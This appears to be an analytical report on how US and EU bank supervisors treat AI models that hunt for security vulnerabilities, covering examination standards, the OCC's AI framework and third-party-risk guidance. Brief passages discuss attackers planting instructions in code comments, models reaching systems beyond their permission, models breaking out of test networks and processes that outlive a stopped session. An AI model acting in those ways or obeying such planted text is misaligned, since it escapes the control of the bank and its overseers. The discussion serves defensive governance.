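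| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm if it continues, or that has already caused it | Obey the order and, in some cases, pay a fine |

A material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund can substitute for material harm to the bank. Financial harm means losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. "Likely" means more than possible, but the agencies declined to set a percentage.

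Suppose an examiner finds that a bank keeps no logs of what its model does. Unless the examiner can connect the missing logs to material financial harm, the finding is an observation, which the bank may ignore. Examiners cannot demand an action plan for an observation, and they cannot escalate it to a matter requiring attention just because the bank has ignored it for years. They can escalate it if the bank or its operating environment changes enough for the missing logs to meet that test, as might happen when a much stronger attacking model arrives.

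The examiner has a better case if the model finds a working route into the payments system and the bank leaves it open for months. In the Federal Register, the agencies explain that whether a cyber weakness counts depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, after allowing for other controls. They give poor patch management as an example of a weakness that other controls may not readily offset. They also require examiners to rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning", and a confirmed finding with a working exploit provides such facts.

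An outage that the model itself causes falls in between. A day without payments might seriously harm a small bank but barely reduce a very large bank's annual earnings. The agencies partly account for this by lowering the threshold for material harm as a bank's size, complexity and other risks increase, and by looking more closely at individual business lines. Even so, an examiner would have to show a real financial effect, not just embarrassment.

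A violation of banking law can also support a matter requiring attention, but the agencies intend to rely only on substantive violations, such as repeated ones or those that do more than minimal harm to customers. The OCC has proposed writing that distinction into its rules. Falling short of guidelines "such as" the safety-and-soundness standards does not count as a violation. The agencies don't name the security standards as an example, but they issued them partly under section 39, the same section behind the safety-and-soundness standards, so the same treatment probably applies. If so, an examiner who found that a bank never tested its key controls would have to show likely or foreseeable financial harm, or use the slower section 39 plan process.

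The new definition does not apply to individuals, so the agencies will judge a reckless security chief by the older standards. It also does not affect New York's power to enforce Part 500.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, as Consumer Finance Monitor noted. *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* (Bracken, 2026) describes the separate policy the Fed issued in September. Under this policy, Fed staff can bring an enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice only if they believe the practice creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the organisation's financial condition. At a group such as JPMorgan, the parent company and the main bank now face differently worded tests for the same tool.

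### The agencies' reasons and Warren's objection

The OCC and the FDIC want examiners and banks to put material financial risks ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". They argue that a written definition gives banks a clear national standard and leaves boards more room to use their own judgement. They cite the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks as evidence that supervisors should concentrate on financial weaknesses. The OCC expects to issue fewer matters requiring attention and estimates that banks will probably save more than $100 million a year.

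Critics told the agencies that a "likely" test would often make supervisors act too late and would keep them from addressing unlikely events with severe consequences. The agencies replied that the standard for a matter requiring attention is lower than for enforcement, so examiners can still intervene early. In its cost analysis, the OCC acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, but considered this unlikely.

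On 23 October Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to all three agencies asking them to withdraw the changes. In Bracken's account, she told the Federal Reserve that cybersecurity assessments involve varied probability estimates, and that AI is developing so quickly that it may be hard to tell whether a risk is "abnormal". She argued that examiners who saw unsafe practices might therefore be unable to act, and that banks would have less incentive to maintain rigorous controls. She objected to the OCC and FDIC rule because examiners could act only on "likely" harm, not on harm that was only possible or plausible. As evidence of the danger, she cited recent attacks in which AI models broke into systems, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents.

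Her criticism of the joint rule, as Bracken reports it, goes too far, because an agency can issue a matter requiring attention even when harm is not likely. But her point about probabilities is a good one. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds that an attacker will find a particular flaw this year, so a bank will often be able to argue that harm is speculative. The objection is weakest for a confirmed flaw that a bank has failed to patch, where the evidence is solid, and much stronger for faults in how a bank runs its model, such as missing logs, unchecked ratings or an account with too much access. The agencies now give less priority to these process failings, which may cause no financial harm until the model damages a live system.

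The Federal Reserve confirmed that it had received the letter but did not comment further, and the OCC and the FDIC did not respond before Bracken's article appeared on 26 October. A month earlier, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman had said that, in general, she wanted bank boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents, and supervision to be tailored to a bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*. American Banker had expected progressive Democrats to keep up the pressure on bank regulators if their party retook either house of Congress, and the Democrats won both in November.

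## What do US examiners ask about AI used in security?

US examiners mostly ask what a bank's AI tools can reach, who can stop them, and how the bank would manage if a tool or its supplier failed. By October 2026 they were reportedly also asking whether banks use AI agents in cyber defence. The most detailed public guide to their thinking is *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, which the OCC issued to its examiners as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. It provides some guidance on generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 excludes, but it sets no expectations for banks.

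The OCC uses "superintelligence" in the framework's title for everything that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, including a program that only drafts letters, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It took the term from Executive Order 14434. The word usually means AI far more capable than any human. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

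### A document for examiners

The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their AI or how they manage its risks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording reflects this. Most of the controls in the framework are things a bank "may" do, whereas the security standards list things a bank "shall" do, as a law firm's summary shows (Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026)).

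Under its own regulations, the OCC will not issue a matter requiring attention over "non-compliance" with guidance, although examiners may cite guidance to give examples of safe and sound conduct. The framework presumably carries no more weight than guidance, since the OCC did not address it to banks. If an examiner finds that a bank never wrote down what its vulnerability-hunting model is allowed to do, the examiner can ask why, but cannot demand a correction just because the framework mentions such a record. Demanding a correction would require a violation of law or conduct serious enough to meet the higher standard for supervisory criticism.

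Even so, a bank has good reason to read the document. Morrison Foerster point out that it indicates what examiners may consider, so a bank can use it to prepare for an examination. If an examiner asks about a control in the framework that the bank doesn't use, a good answer is that the bank considered the control and doesn't need it, with the reasons. The OCC intends to update the text regularly, which is a reason not to build a compliance programme around its exact wording.

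The framework covers AI in "normal-course business activities". The OCC's examples include payments, fraud detection, operations and risk management, but not security testing. But the list is open-ended, and the OCC names defence against cyber threats among the benefits of AI. The framework therefore probably covers a tool that a bank runs every week to find flaws in its payments software.

Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. For a vulnerability-hunting model, they would look mainly at operational risk, which covers failures of systems, people and processes. A bank does not need a separate AI risk appetite (a statement of how much AI risk its board will accept), and the OCC does not require it to add up its AI risk across the bank.

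This saves paperwork, but it could hide blind spots shared by teams that use the same model. An OCC examiner can still ask about them, because the framework mentions that a bank may include concentrations in its internal reports.

### The six pillars

The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Some components belong to two pillars, such as cybersecurity, which is part of both control and resilience. The questions in the last column of this table apply each pillar to a vulnerability-hunting model and are not the OCC's.

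| Pillar | What it covers | A question it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the AI may carry out | Which code and networks may the model examine, and may it run exploits there? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose | What happens if it misses a serious flaw or takes down a system? |
| Control | Measures against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | What keeps it inside the test network? |
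| Oversight | Who monitors the AI and who is accountable for its use | Which employee answers for the model's account? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures while critical work continues | How quickly can staff stop a run and undo its changes? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did someone outside the team last test them? |

Under the purpose pillar, a bank may document what a tool is and is not for, which data and systems it can access, what it may do there, and when a person should review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change.

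The record for a vulnerability-hunting model could fit on a page. It might allow the model to read the payments code and attack one named test network, keep every exploit inside the container, and require staff to suspend the run if any machine outside that network responds. The record may also cover "who or what" can start the tool. The "what" matters because a bank could set its software-building system to launch the model whenever a developer changes a file, without anyone deciding to start each run. A new version of the model is presumably a material change, since it may be able to carry out attacks that the old version could not.

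### Approving and monitoring

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, or an action before the system carries it out. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the AI and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the possible consequences, how far a mistake can be undone, how autonomous the tool is and how much work it does.

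It makes more sense to require human approval only at the few points where a mistake would be serious, such as choosing a target, handing over log-in details or releasing a patch, and to monitor the rest. Requiring approval for every step would not work, because many copies of the model may run at once, and a person who had to approve all their commands would soon be clicking "yes" without reading.

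"Practical ability" is a demanding test for the monitoring. If an analyst on the night shift sees the model probing the wrong machine but must wake a manager before stopping it, the damage may be done by the time the manager answers. Approval has a different weakness, because a person can study five proposed patches a day properly but probably not five hundred. An examiner who looked only for a signature would not notice whether the patches had been studied properly.

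### Securing and testing the tool

The OCC's cybersecurity component covers the whole life of an AI system, including who has access to it, data integrity, monitoring and incident recovery. Examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the bank's attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to get in.

By that reasoning, a security tool can make a bank easier to attack. An attacker might steal the model's account, or plant instructions in a comment in open-source code and hope the model follows them. Either method gives the attacker far more if the model can log in to live systems than if it can only read files.

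The findings also need protection, because a list of unrepaired flaws with working exploits would be among the most useful files an intruder could take from a bank. The OCC's data governance component covers the data an AI system creates, such as outputs and logs, as well as the data a bank gives it.

Morrison Foerster report that the right range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The framework also adapts ideas from model risk management to AI that changes often, comes from an outside supplier or gives different answers to the same input. All three apply to a vulnerability-hunting model, so a bank that tested the tool in June may need to test it again after the supplier updates it in July.

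The OCC suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A bank could easily concentrate on the average, because its engineers learn every day how many of the model's findings are real. But even a rate of nine in ten doesn't show how often the model accesses systems it isn't permitted to. It might do so once in ten thousand runs, and that one run could matter more than all the false alarms together.

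### Ranking three uses of the same model

A bank may classify each use of AI by risk before deployment and again after a material change. The factors include the consequences of a decision, how easily it can be reversed, the effects on customers, how autonomously the AI acts, how sensitive the data is and what the tool has permission to do. The OCC puts particular weight on the consequences of failure and on "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much deciding and acting the bank has handed to the AI.

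The OCC gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This is a change of emphasis from SR 26-2, in which a model's complexity adds to its inherent risk regardless of its use.

The framework ends with a glossary, definitions of risk tiers and an illustrative method for sorting uses into those tiers. Because the tiers are illustrations, a bank can keep its existing risk scale. The ranking below applies three of the OCC's factors to one vulnerability-hunting model in three jobs. It ranks the jobs only relative to one another and is not an OCC classification.

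| | Reads source code only | Attacks a test copy | May patch live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | Missed flaws, wasted work or a leak of code and findings | A broken copy, or damage to live systems if the isolation fails | An outage or a new flaw in a service that customers use |
| Reversibility | High, except after a leak | High for the copy, much lower for anything outside it | Partial, because staff can restore the old software but not undo every effect of an outage |
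| Transfer of agency | Small: the model chooses what to examine, and people do the rest | Moderate: the model chooses attacks and carries them out | Large: the model changes live systems |
| Relative risk | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

The code reader ranks lowest because engineers review its findings before anything changes in the bank's systems, and they can discard the false ones. This ranking assumes that the bank still has other ways of finding flaws. If the bank dismissed its human testers and treated a clean report as proof that the code was safe, a missed flaw would have much worse consequences, even though the model's permissions would be the same.

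Where the second job ranks depends almost entirely on how well the test copy is isolated. If the copy is not connected to anything else and contains only invented customer records, staff can build another in an hour if the model wrecks it. If the copy contains real records or is still linked to a live system, the second job can be nearly as dangerous as the third. An examiner would learn more from evidence that the bank had tested the isolation than from a network diagram.

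A model that patches live systems ranks highest even if its patches are usually good. A faulty patch could stop payments for an afternoon, and restoring the previous version would not help a customer who had missed a deadline. A bank transfers less agency to the model if a person must approve each patch and has time to understand it. Anthropic's packaged product already requires this approval, so a bank using it as intended would not be giving the model the third job in full. Trying each patch on a few machines first would also limit the consequences.

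A bank's older tools may do surprisingly badly in such a ranking. For example, an ordinary script that installs updates on live servers overnight, with little or no AI, could rank worse than Mythos reading source code.

The OCC is right to put consequences first, but it may underrate the model's sophistication here. A test network's ability to contain a model depends partly on how good the model is at breaking out of networks, and these models are quickly getting better at it. A bank that switches to a stronger model should therefore classify the use again, even if the model's formal permissions have not changed. The framework allows this because a bank may repeat the assessment after any material change.

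### From a pause to direct questions

Examiners were asking about AI well before Mythos. In May 2025, the GAO reported that some financial regulators had conducted examinations focused on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). At the time, the regulators relied mainly on existing laws, guidance and ordinary risk-based examinations.

In May 2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations, the first known step by US examiners after Mythos arrived. The pause makes sense because the specialists who prepare documents for examiners are often the ones who patch flaws. But it also meant fewer outside checks in the months when banks were first running a powerful and unfamiliar tool.

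The OCC's trial of Mythos, which The Next Web reported, may have made up for a little of this. Examiners who have seen such a model produce different findings from the same code can better question a bank that cites a single run with no findings as evidence that its code is secure.

By June, examiners were routinely asking banks about AI. The OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story citing people familiar with the matter. It names lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, so security tools were not an obvious priority. One source said that AI came up in every bank examination. Examiners asked in writing and in conversation to learn how banks used AI, and had not yet given them instructions.

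The examiners were most concerned that an AI system might do or access more than the bank intended. They asked whether tools could reach data beyond their authorised limits, or infer it by combining information from several systems.

That concern applies differently to a vulnerability-hunting model because it is meant to get past log-in checks, while a lending model that gets into files it should not see has malfunctioned. The bank has to show that the vulnerability-hunting model did this only on the systems staff had chosen. A log of each command and each machine the model contacted would be far better evidence than a policy document.

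Examiners also asked about "kill switches", which let a bank shut a system down, and about who has the authority to use them. Ending this tool's session may not be enough, because that stops new commands, but a program the model has already started on a test machine may keep running. Staff may also need to disable the model's accounts and disconnect the test network. They should probably practise the shutdown, because stopping an attack halfway can leave a system in a state nobody has seen before.

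Examiners also asked about suppliers and their subcontractors, the protection of client data, and plans for a failure, according to The Daily Record. One source said examiners wanted to know whether banks had an exit strategy if a supplier suffered a safety breach. The shutdown of Mythos 5 that same month showed that a bank could lose its tool even without a breach.

### The questions turn to security

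Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state supervisors got their own guide to examining AI in September, when the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, many of them small, while the biggest banks mostly have national charters. Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon are important exceptions, so state examiners have some authority over some of the earliest users of Mythos Preview.

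A state-chartered bank may therefore have to explain the same tool to state examiners who sort AI into tiers and to federal examiners who use a different approach. It makes sense to keep one good description of the tool, its permissions and its owner, and adapt it for each group of examiners as needed.

The OCC also updated its Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program in September. Examiners use it to plan and carry out general reviews of a bank's cyber defences. The OCC released the original in June 2023. Its objectives and procedures were in line with existing guidance and with the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, according to *OCC Releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023), a summary by ICBA, a trade group for community banks. Like the later AI framework, the original program created no new expectations, and banks did not have to use it to assess themselves.

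NIST organises security work under functions such as identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them. A review organised this way would cover a vulnerability-hunting model at least twice, first as a way of identifying flaws, which is evidence that the bank takes security seriously, and again as a system with privileged access that the bank has to protect. A good examiner will keep asking how the bank protects the model, even though the security team will naturally want to talk about the flaws it finds.

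In October, Reuters reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The regulators asked whether banks used AI agents in cyber defence, whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, and whether they deployed technology developed in China.

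Of the reported questions, the one about cyber defence comes closest to asking about models that hunt for vulnerabilities. It is broader because it also covers agents that block suspicious traffic or sort alarms. If a bank answers "yes", the examiner will presumably then ask what the agent can change without a person's approval.

The question about Chinese technology matters most to banks that want to run a downloadable model on their own machines. Running it there keeps source code off an outside supplier's servers, but the bank then has to know where the model came from and what it might do. The OCC calls this "provenance" in its framework and includes it among the factors in classifying risk. The question doesn't amount to a ban on such models, but a bank that uses one should be ready to explain how it tested the model and what access it cut off.

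All this evidence about examiners' questions comes from unnamed Reuters sources, three for most of the June report and six for the October report, which also covered Europe. Examination discussions are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks heard each question or how hard examiners pressed for an answer. In June the Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC did not respond. But the OCC's November framework covers many of the same topics, including limits on access, human intervention, suppliers and plans for failure, which makes the earlier accounts more credible.

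### Tailoring to the bank

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has been cautious about adding requirements for banks. In her May speech calling for an assessment of existing guidance, she noted that banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks for AI, The Daily Record reports. She did not explain in that speech, or in her September call for tailored supervision, how a bank should control a model that hunts for vulnerabilities, but her remarks suggest that she would rather adjust supervision to each bank than write one detailed rule for all of them.

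The OCC takes a similar approach in its framework. According to Newsroom America, examiners of community banks should tailor their work to each bank's size, complexity and risk profile, and to the consequences and autonomy of its AI. If a small bank scans its own website's code once a month and an engineer reads every finding, a short conversation should be enough to answer an examiner's questions. A global bank that runs thousands of attacks against copies of its payments systems should expect to produce logs, test results and the names of the people who can stop a run.

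A small bank can take more risk with AI than a large one. If it let a model patch its only payments system, it would hand over more control, with worse consequences for its customers, than a large bank that used the model only to read code. Most small banks would find it hard to let a model patch their systems, because they rent their main banking software from outside companies. They may have neither the source code nor permission to attack a copy, so an examiner's questions about flaws in that software soon become questions about the supplier.

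## How do third-party-risk rules treat the company that supplies the model?

Third-party-risk rules hold the bank responsible for its supplier and mostly do not regulate the supplier directly. A US bank that uses a model from an AI laboratory, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is expected to learn what it can about the company, negotiate a contract, monitor the service and plan for losing it. In the United States these steps come from non-binding guidance, which the agencies proposed in September 2026 to replace with a looser text. The EU has made many of these steps law. The EU and Britain can also supervise the most important suppliers directly, but the EU's first list of them, from November 2025, included no AI laboratory, and Britain had designated no suppliers by January 2026.

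### The 2023 guidance, stage by stage

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued the current US text, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, in June 2023. It is the main US guidance on companies that supply vulnerability-hunting models, because the agencies excluded such tools from SR 26-2, including its part on vendors' products.

The 2023 text covers any business arrangement, with or without a contract or payment. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage credits to Project Glasswing participants, and a bank that runs Mythos Preview on those credits has a third-party relationship, just as a paying bank does. The list price is $25 per million tokens (fragments of words or code) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it returns.

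Banks should spend the most effort on suppliers that support "critical activities", which are those that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fell short, or that could significantly affect customers, finances or operations. Each bank draws up its own list of these activities. It would probably include using a model as the main check of payments software, but not using one occasionally to double-check the work of human testers.

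RegReport's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023) lists the agencies' five stages of a third-party relationship: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination.

During planning, staff work out what they want from the tool, which systems and confidential information it will access, whether they have enough people to oversee it, and how they would move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. The board may approve the plan if the activity is critical. Goldman Sachs had Mythos Preview within about a week of its public announcement, so the bank's planning either was very fast or began before the announcement.

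Due diligence is the bank's investigation of the supplier. The agencies list 14 subjects for it, from finances and insurance to subcontractors. Information security deserves the most attention here, because the laboratory's servers may hold the bank's source code and a list of ways to break it. The bank would want to know who can access that material and what the laboratory's own penetration tests found.

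The contract should limit what the laboratory may do with the bank's information. It should also give the bank the right to audit the laboratory, and require the laboratory to report breaches promptly and to return or destroy the bank's data when the contract ends. For some relationships, it should state that regulators may examine the work and see the documents.

The first Glasswing members had signed confidentiality agreements, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, and Anthropic relaxed the terms only in May. Quartz (2026) reported that members may now disclose that they take part and share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including regulators. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that they must follow responsible disclosure norms. The earlier agreements could hardly have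 kept an examiner from seeing a bank's own records, but they may have discouraged staff from volunteering a finding or warning another bank that ran the same software.

The bank monitors the supplier for as long as the relationship lasts, checking that its controls still work and that it is meeting its obligations. Before the relationship ends, the bank needs enough notice to move the work without interruption, and it needs to know what will happen to its code and findings.

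### What a bank can learn about a laboratory

The table lists four things about a laboratory that matter particularly to a bank handing over its source code. For each, it compares what the 2023 guidance recommends with what Anthropic's public programme page for Glasswing covers. The contracts are private and may include some of what the page omits.

| Subject | 2023 US guidance | Glasswing programme page |
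|---|---|---|
| Training data | Contract terms on how the supplier may use the bank's information; nothing specific on what a model learned from | Describes a general-purpose model; nothing on its training data |
| Changes to the model | Notice of significant strategic or operational changes | Calls the model a "gated research preview"; nothing on notice |
| Staff access | Background checks on people who can reach systems or confidential information, and limits on access to data | Nothing |
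| Retention of code | Timely return or destruction when the relationship ends | Nothing |

The contract governs whether the laboratory may train later models on the bank's code, and a bank should insist on a clear answer. It is harder to find out what data the current model was trained on. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), which the US trade group wrote with three other industry bodies, warns that even an AI vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the development information that supervisors' guidance envisages.

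This gap is less serious for a security tool than for a lending model, where biased data can lead to unfair decisions about customers. A bank can test a vulnerability-hunting model on code whose flaws it already knows. It should take care with old software, though, because many banks still run systems written in COBOL, a language from 1959, and a model may have been trained on much less COBOL than modern code.

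Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to watch for misuse of Mythos Preview. For Glasswing members, the classifiers monitor exchanges but don't block them. A legitimate session in which the model writes an exploit for a bank's payments system looks much like misuse, so the classifiers may flag it and Anthropic's staff may read it. The bank should therefore ask who reads flagged sessions and how long Anthropic keeps them. A general promise to delete customers' data may not cover flagged sessions.

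If the bank's contract for the model is with a cloud company, the laboratory may be a subcontractor with no direct obligations to the bank. The Consumer Bankers Association wants the agencies to confirm that a bank's duties stop at its direct supplier, which would oversee the next company in the chain. That limit makes less sense for the laboratory than for a firm that cleans a data centre, because the laboratory makes the product whose behaviour the bank is worried about. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank should consider more detailed contract terms where subcontracting is integral to the service.

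If a supplier won't share information, the agencies expect the bank to record what it could not find out and to understand the resulting risk. The bank may then look for other evidence, add controls or choose another supplier. Tests published by the AI Security Institute can provide evidence of what a model can do, but they don't cover where the bank's code goes. One added control might be to give the model one application at a time, so that a single leak doesn't expose them all.

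Choosing another supplier is often the least realistic option. The Consumer Bankers Association's report, which followed a roundtable that included Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase, argues that banks can't credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere when only a few companies build frontier models. Representatives of banks and financial technology firms wrote the report, so they have an interest in persuading examiners to be lenient about missing paperwork. But they are surely right that banks had little bargaining power in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was deciding which organisations could have Mythos Preview. Rival models have since weakened Anthropic's position somewhat.

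### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

The June shutdown of Mythos 5, after a US directive against its use by foreign nationals, was an early test of these arrangements. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. This would be a new task for a bank's security team, which may include analysts from many countries.

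Access was due to resume on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the service returned with a new classifier to block exploit attempts, and Anthropic was restoring access platform by platform. If the classifier stopped the model from writing some of the exploits that engineers use to confirm findings, a bank would see fewer confirmed findings in July than in early June. Since the model's name would be the same in both months, the bank could wrongly conclude that its software had improved.

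A contract can help with this kind of change by requiring notice of new filters as well as new versions. The bank can also ask to keep the old version for a few weeks while it compares the two. A contract can't do much about a government order. Anthropic would have had to obey the directive whatever it had promised its customers, and a continuity clause could have given a bank a refund or a little warning at most.

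A bank protects itself by being able to carry on without the supplier. The 2023 guidance recommends planning for a move to another company or in-house. Both are easier with a vulnerability-hunting model than with most banking technology, because the model doesn't hold customers' accounts and there is little to migrate. A bank could keep a second supplier under contract, or a downloadable model on its own machines, and occasionally run the backup on the same code to see how much it misses. It would also need to store a copy of every open finding on its own systems, or staff could lose the repair list along with the tool.

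### The September 2026 proposal

On 11 September 2026 the three banking agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed guidance to replace the 2023 text. Comments were first due by 16 November, but the agencies extended the deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 text remains in effect until the agencies finalize the new guidance and rescind the old.

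According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies propose replacing the five stages with four components: identifying and assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, making informed decisions about which remaining risks to accept, and establishing appropriate governance.

| | 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
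|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that need most attention | Those that support "critical activities" | "Higher-risk" relationships |
| Detail | Long lists of factors for due diligence, contracts and monitoring | Lists of factors for areas such as contracts and monitoring removed |
| Record of suppliers | A complete inventory | An inventory "may be useful"; banks may leave out low-risk suppliers |
| The bank's own risk assessment | Banks identify their own critical activities | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |
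| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding; departing from it is not enough for supervisory action |

A relationship would be higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law, or if there is a material likelihood of a disruption that could materially harm the bank's financial condition.

By this definition, an AI laboratory that supplies only a vulnerability-hunting model would often not count as higher-risk. If the model became unavailable for three weeks, a bank with conventional scanners and human testers could still test its defences and process payments. A bank that relied on the model for all its real testing might be closer to breaking the law, because the federal security standards require regular testing.

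An intruder could also copy details of the bank's unrepaired flaws from the laboratory's servers without disrupting its service. Under the 2023 definition, the activity could count as critical because the supplier would have failed to meet expectations and exposed the bank to significant risk. Under the proposed definition, as Morrison Foerster describes it, a leak would fit only if "disrupted" had an unusually wide meaning. A sensible bank would still identify this risk under the first component, which covers all applicable risks, and the binding security standards would apply if customer information was involved. But the definition determines where examiners look hardest, and commenters have until 16 December to suggest adding theft of confidential information to the proposed version.

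The agencies see the 2023 third-party guidance as too detailed and want examiners to stop treating it as a checklist. Many banks also object to examiners using it that way, but the Consumer Bankers Association asked the agencies in May to keep the detail. Banks told the association's roundtable that they cite specific passages when a large technology company resists a request for information. One participant said that excluding generative and agentic AI from the model risk guidance was the kind of change that could also do damage if made to the third-party guidance.

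This is a good argument for a bank negotiating with an AI laboratory. Anthropic's lawyers have little reason to accept an audit clause just because the bank wants one, but they have more reason if a federal text recommends it. A bank could still quote the 2023 lists after the agencies withdraw them, but they would carry less weight. However, the agencies' greater deference would help a bank that had tried and failed to get the clause. It could document its reasons for accepting the risk and expect the examiner to take them seriously.

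Banks might regain some of the lost leverage by sharing the work of assessing suppliers. The proposal would recognise consortiums and standard-setting bodies as ways to manage supplier risk. Morrison Foerster treat this as an addition, although the 2023 guidance already let banks use consortiums for due diligence and noted that they may get better terms by negotiating as a group. In late November a voluntary body, the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, began work on streamlining how financial firms assess technology suppliers (Jaeger, 2026, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology*). One thorough review of a laboratory's data handling would be more useful than 200 questionnaires its staff answer by copying and pasting. Each bank would still have to judge its own use of the model.

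The Federal Reserve has also proposed a separate guide for the traditional community banks it supervises, with the same December deadline. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, refused to support the 2023 guidance. RegReport quotes her complaint that the Fed's earlier guidance had come with "several implementation aids and tools".

### Can US agencies examine an AI laboratory?

Bank supervisors can probably examine the service that an AI laboratory provides to a bank, though the law is unclear and the agencies have other priorities. The relevant statute is the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which dates from when banks were starting to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centres.

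If a bank has someone else perform a service that the Act authorises, the Act lets the bank's federal supervisor regulate and examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. Hudson Cook's *OCC requests feedback on community banks’ engagement* notes that the OCC reminded suppliers of this when it issued its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025).

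It is unclear whether searching code for security flaws is an authorised service under the Act. One part of the Act lists tasks such as sorting cheques and posting interest, along with "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Searching code is not obviously any of these, so a lawyer for the laboratory would argue that the Act doesn't cover it. A lawyer for the OCC would point to another part, which lets companies owned by banks perform a much wider range of services that the banks could lawfully perform for themselves. Banks have always been free to test their own security, so on that reading the service is covered. The second reading fits the purpose of the Act better, because a bank shouldn't be able to avoid supervision of its work by hiring someone else to do it.

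Even on the broad reading, the Act covers only the laboratory's performance of services for banks. Examiners could reasonably ask how the laboratory stores a bank's code and who can read it. It would be hard to justify using the Act to inspect how the laboratory trains its next model or decides when to release it.

The Act also requires the bank to notify its federal supervisor of a covered service within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. A bank that is unsure whether the Act covers its tool loses little by sending the notice.

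Examiners might not use the Act to inspect a laboratory. The Consumer Bankers Association mentions doubts about which companies the Act covers, a shortage of examiners and the difficulty of inspecting a large technology company with methods designed for banks. It is also unsettled whether an agency could issue a matter requiring attention directly to a supplier that is not a bank. The association doesn't recommend relying on the Act immediately, but suggests that the agencies make clear they are prepared to use it against suppliers that repeatedly refuse reasonable requests. The possibility of an examination might be enough to change how a laboratory negotiates. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so the number of examinations would be manageable.

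For now the agencies are concentrating on core providers, the companies that run smaller banks' main account and payment systems. Regulators say these providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026). Campbell describes the agencies' September measure as a proposed rule, but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists it as an interagency statement on risk-based supervision. The complaint about transparency would apply equally to an AI laboratory.

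### The EU's contract rules and direct oversight

Euro-area banks have much less freedom to accept a supplier's standard terms. DORA's chapter on suppliers, Articles 28 to 44, applies to information and communication technology (ICT) services, which would include a model that a bank uses over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that the European Banking Authority's September 2026 guidelines cover suppliers of other kinds of service. DORA is therefore the relevant text for this tool.

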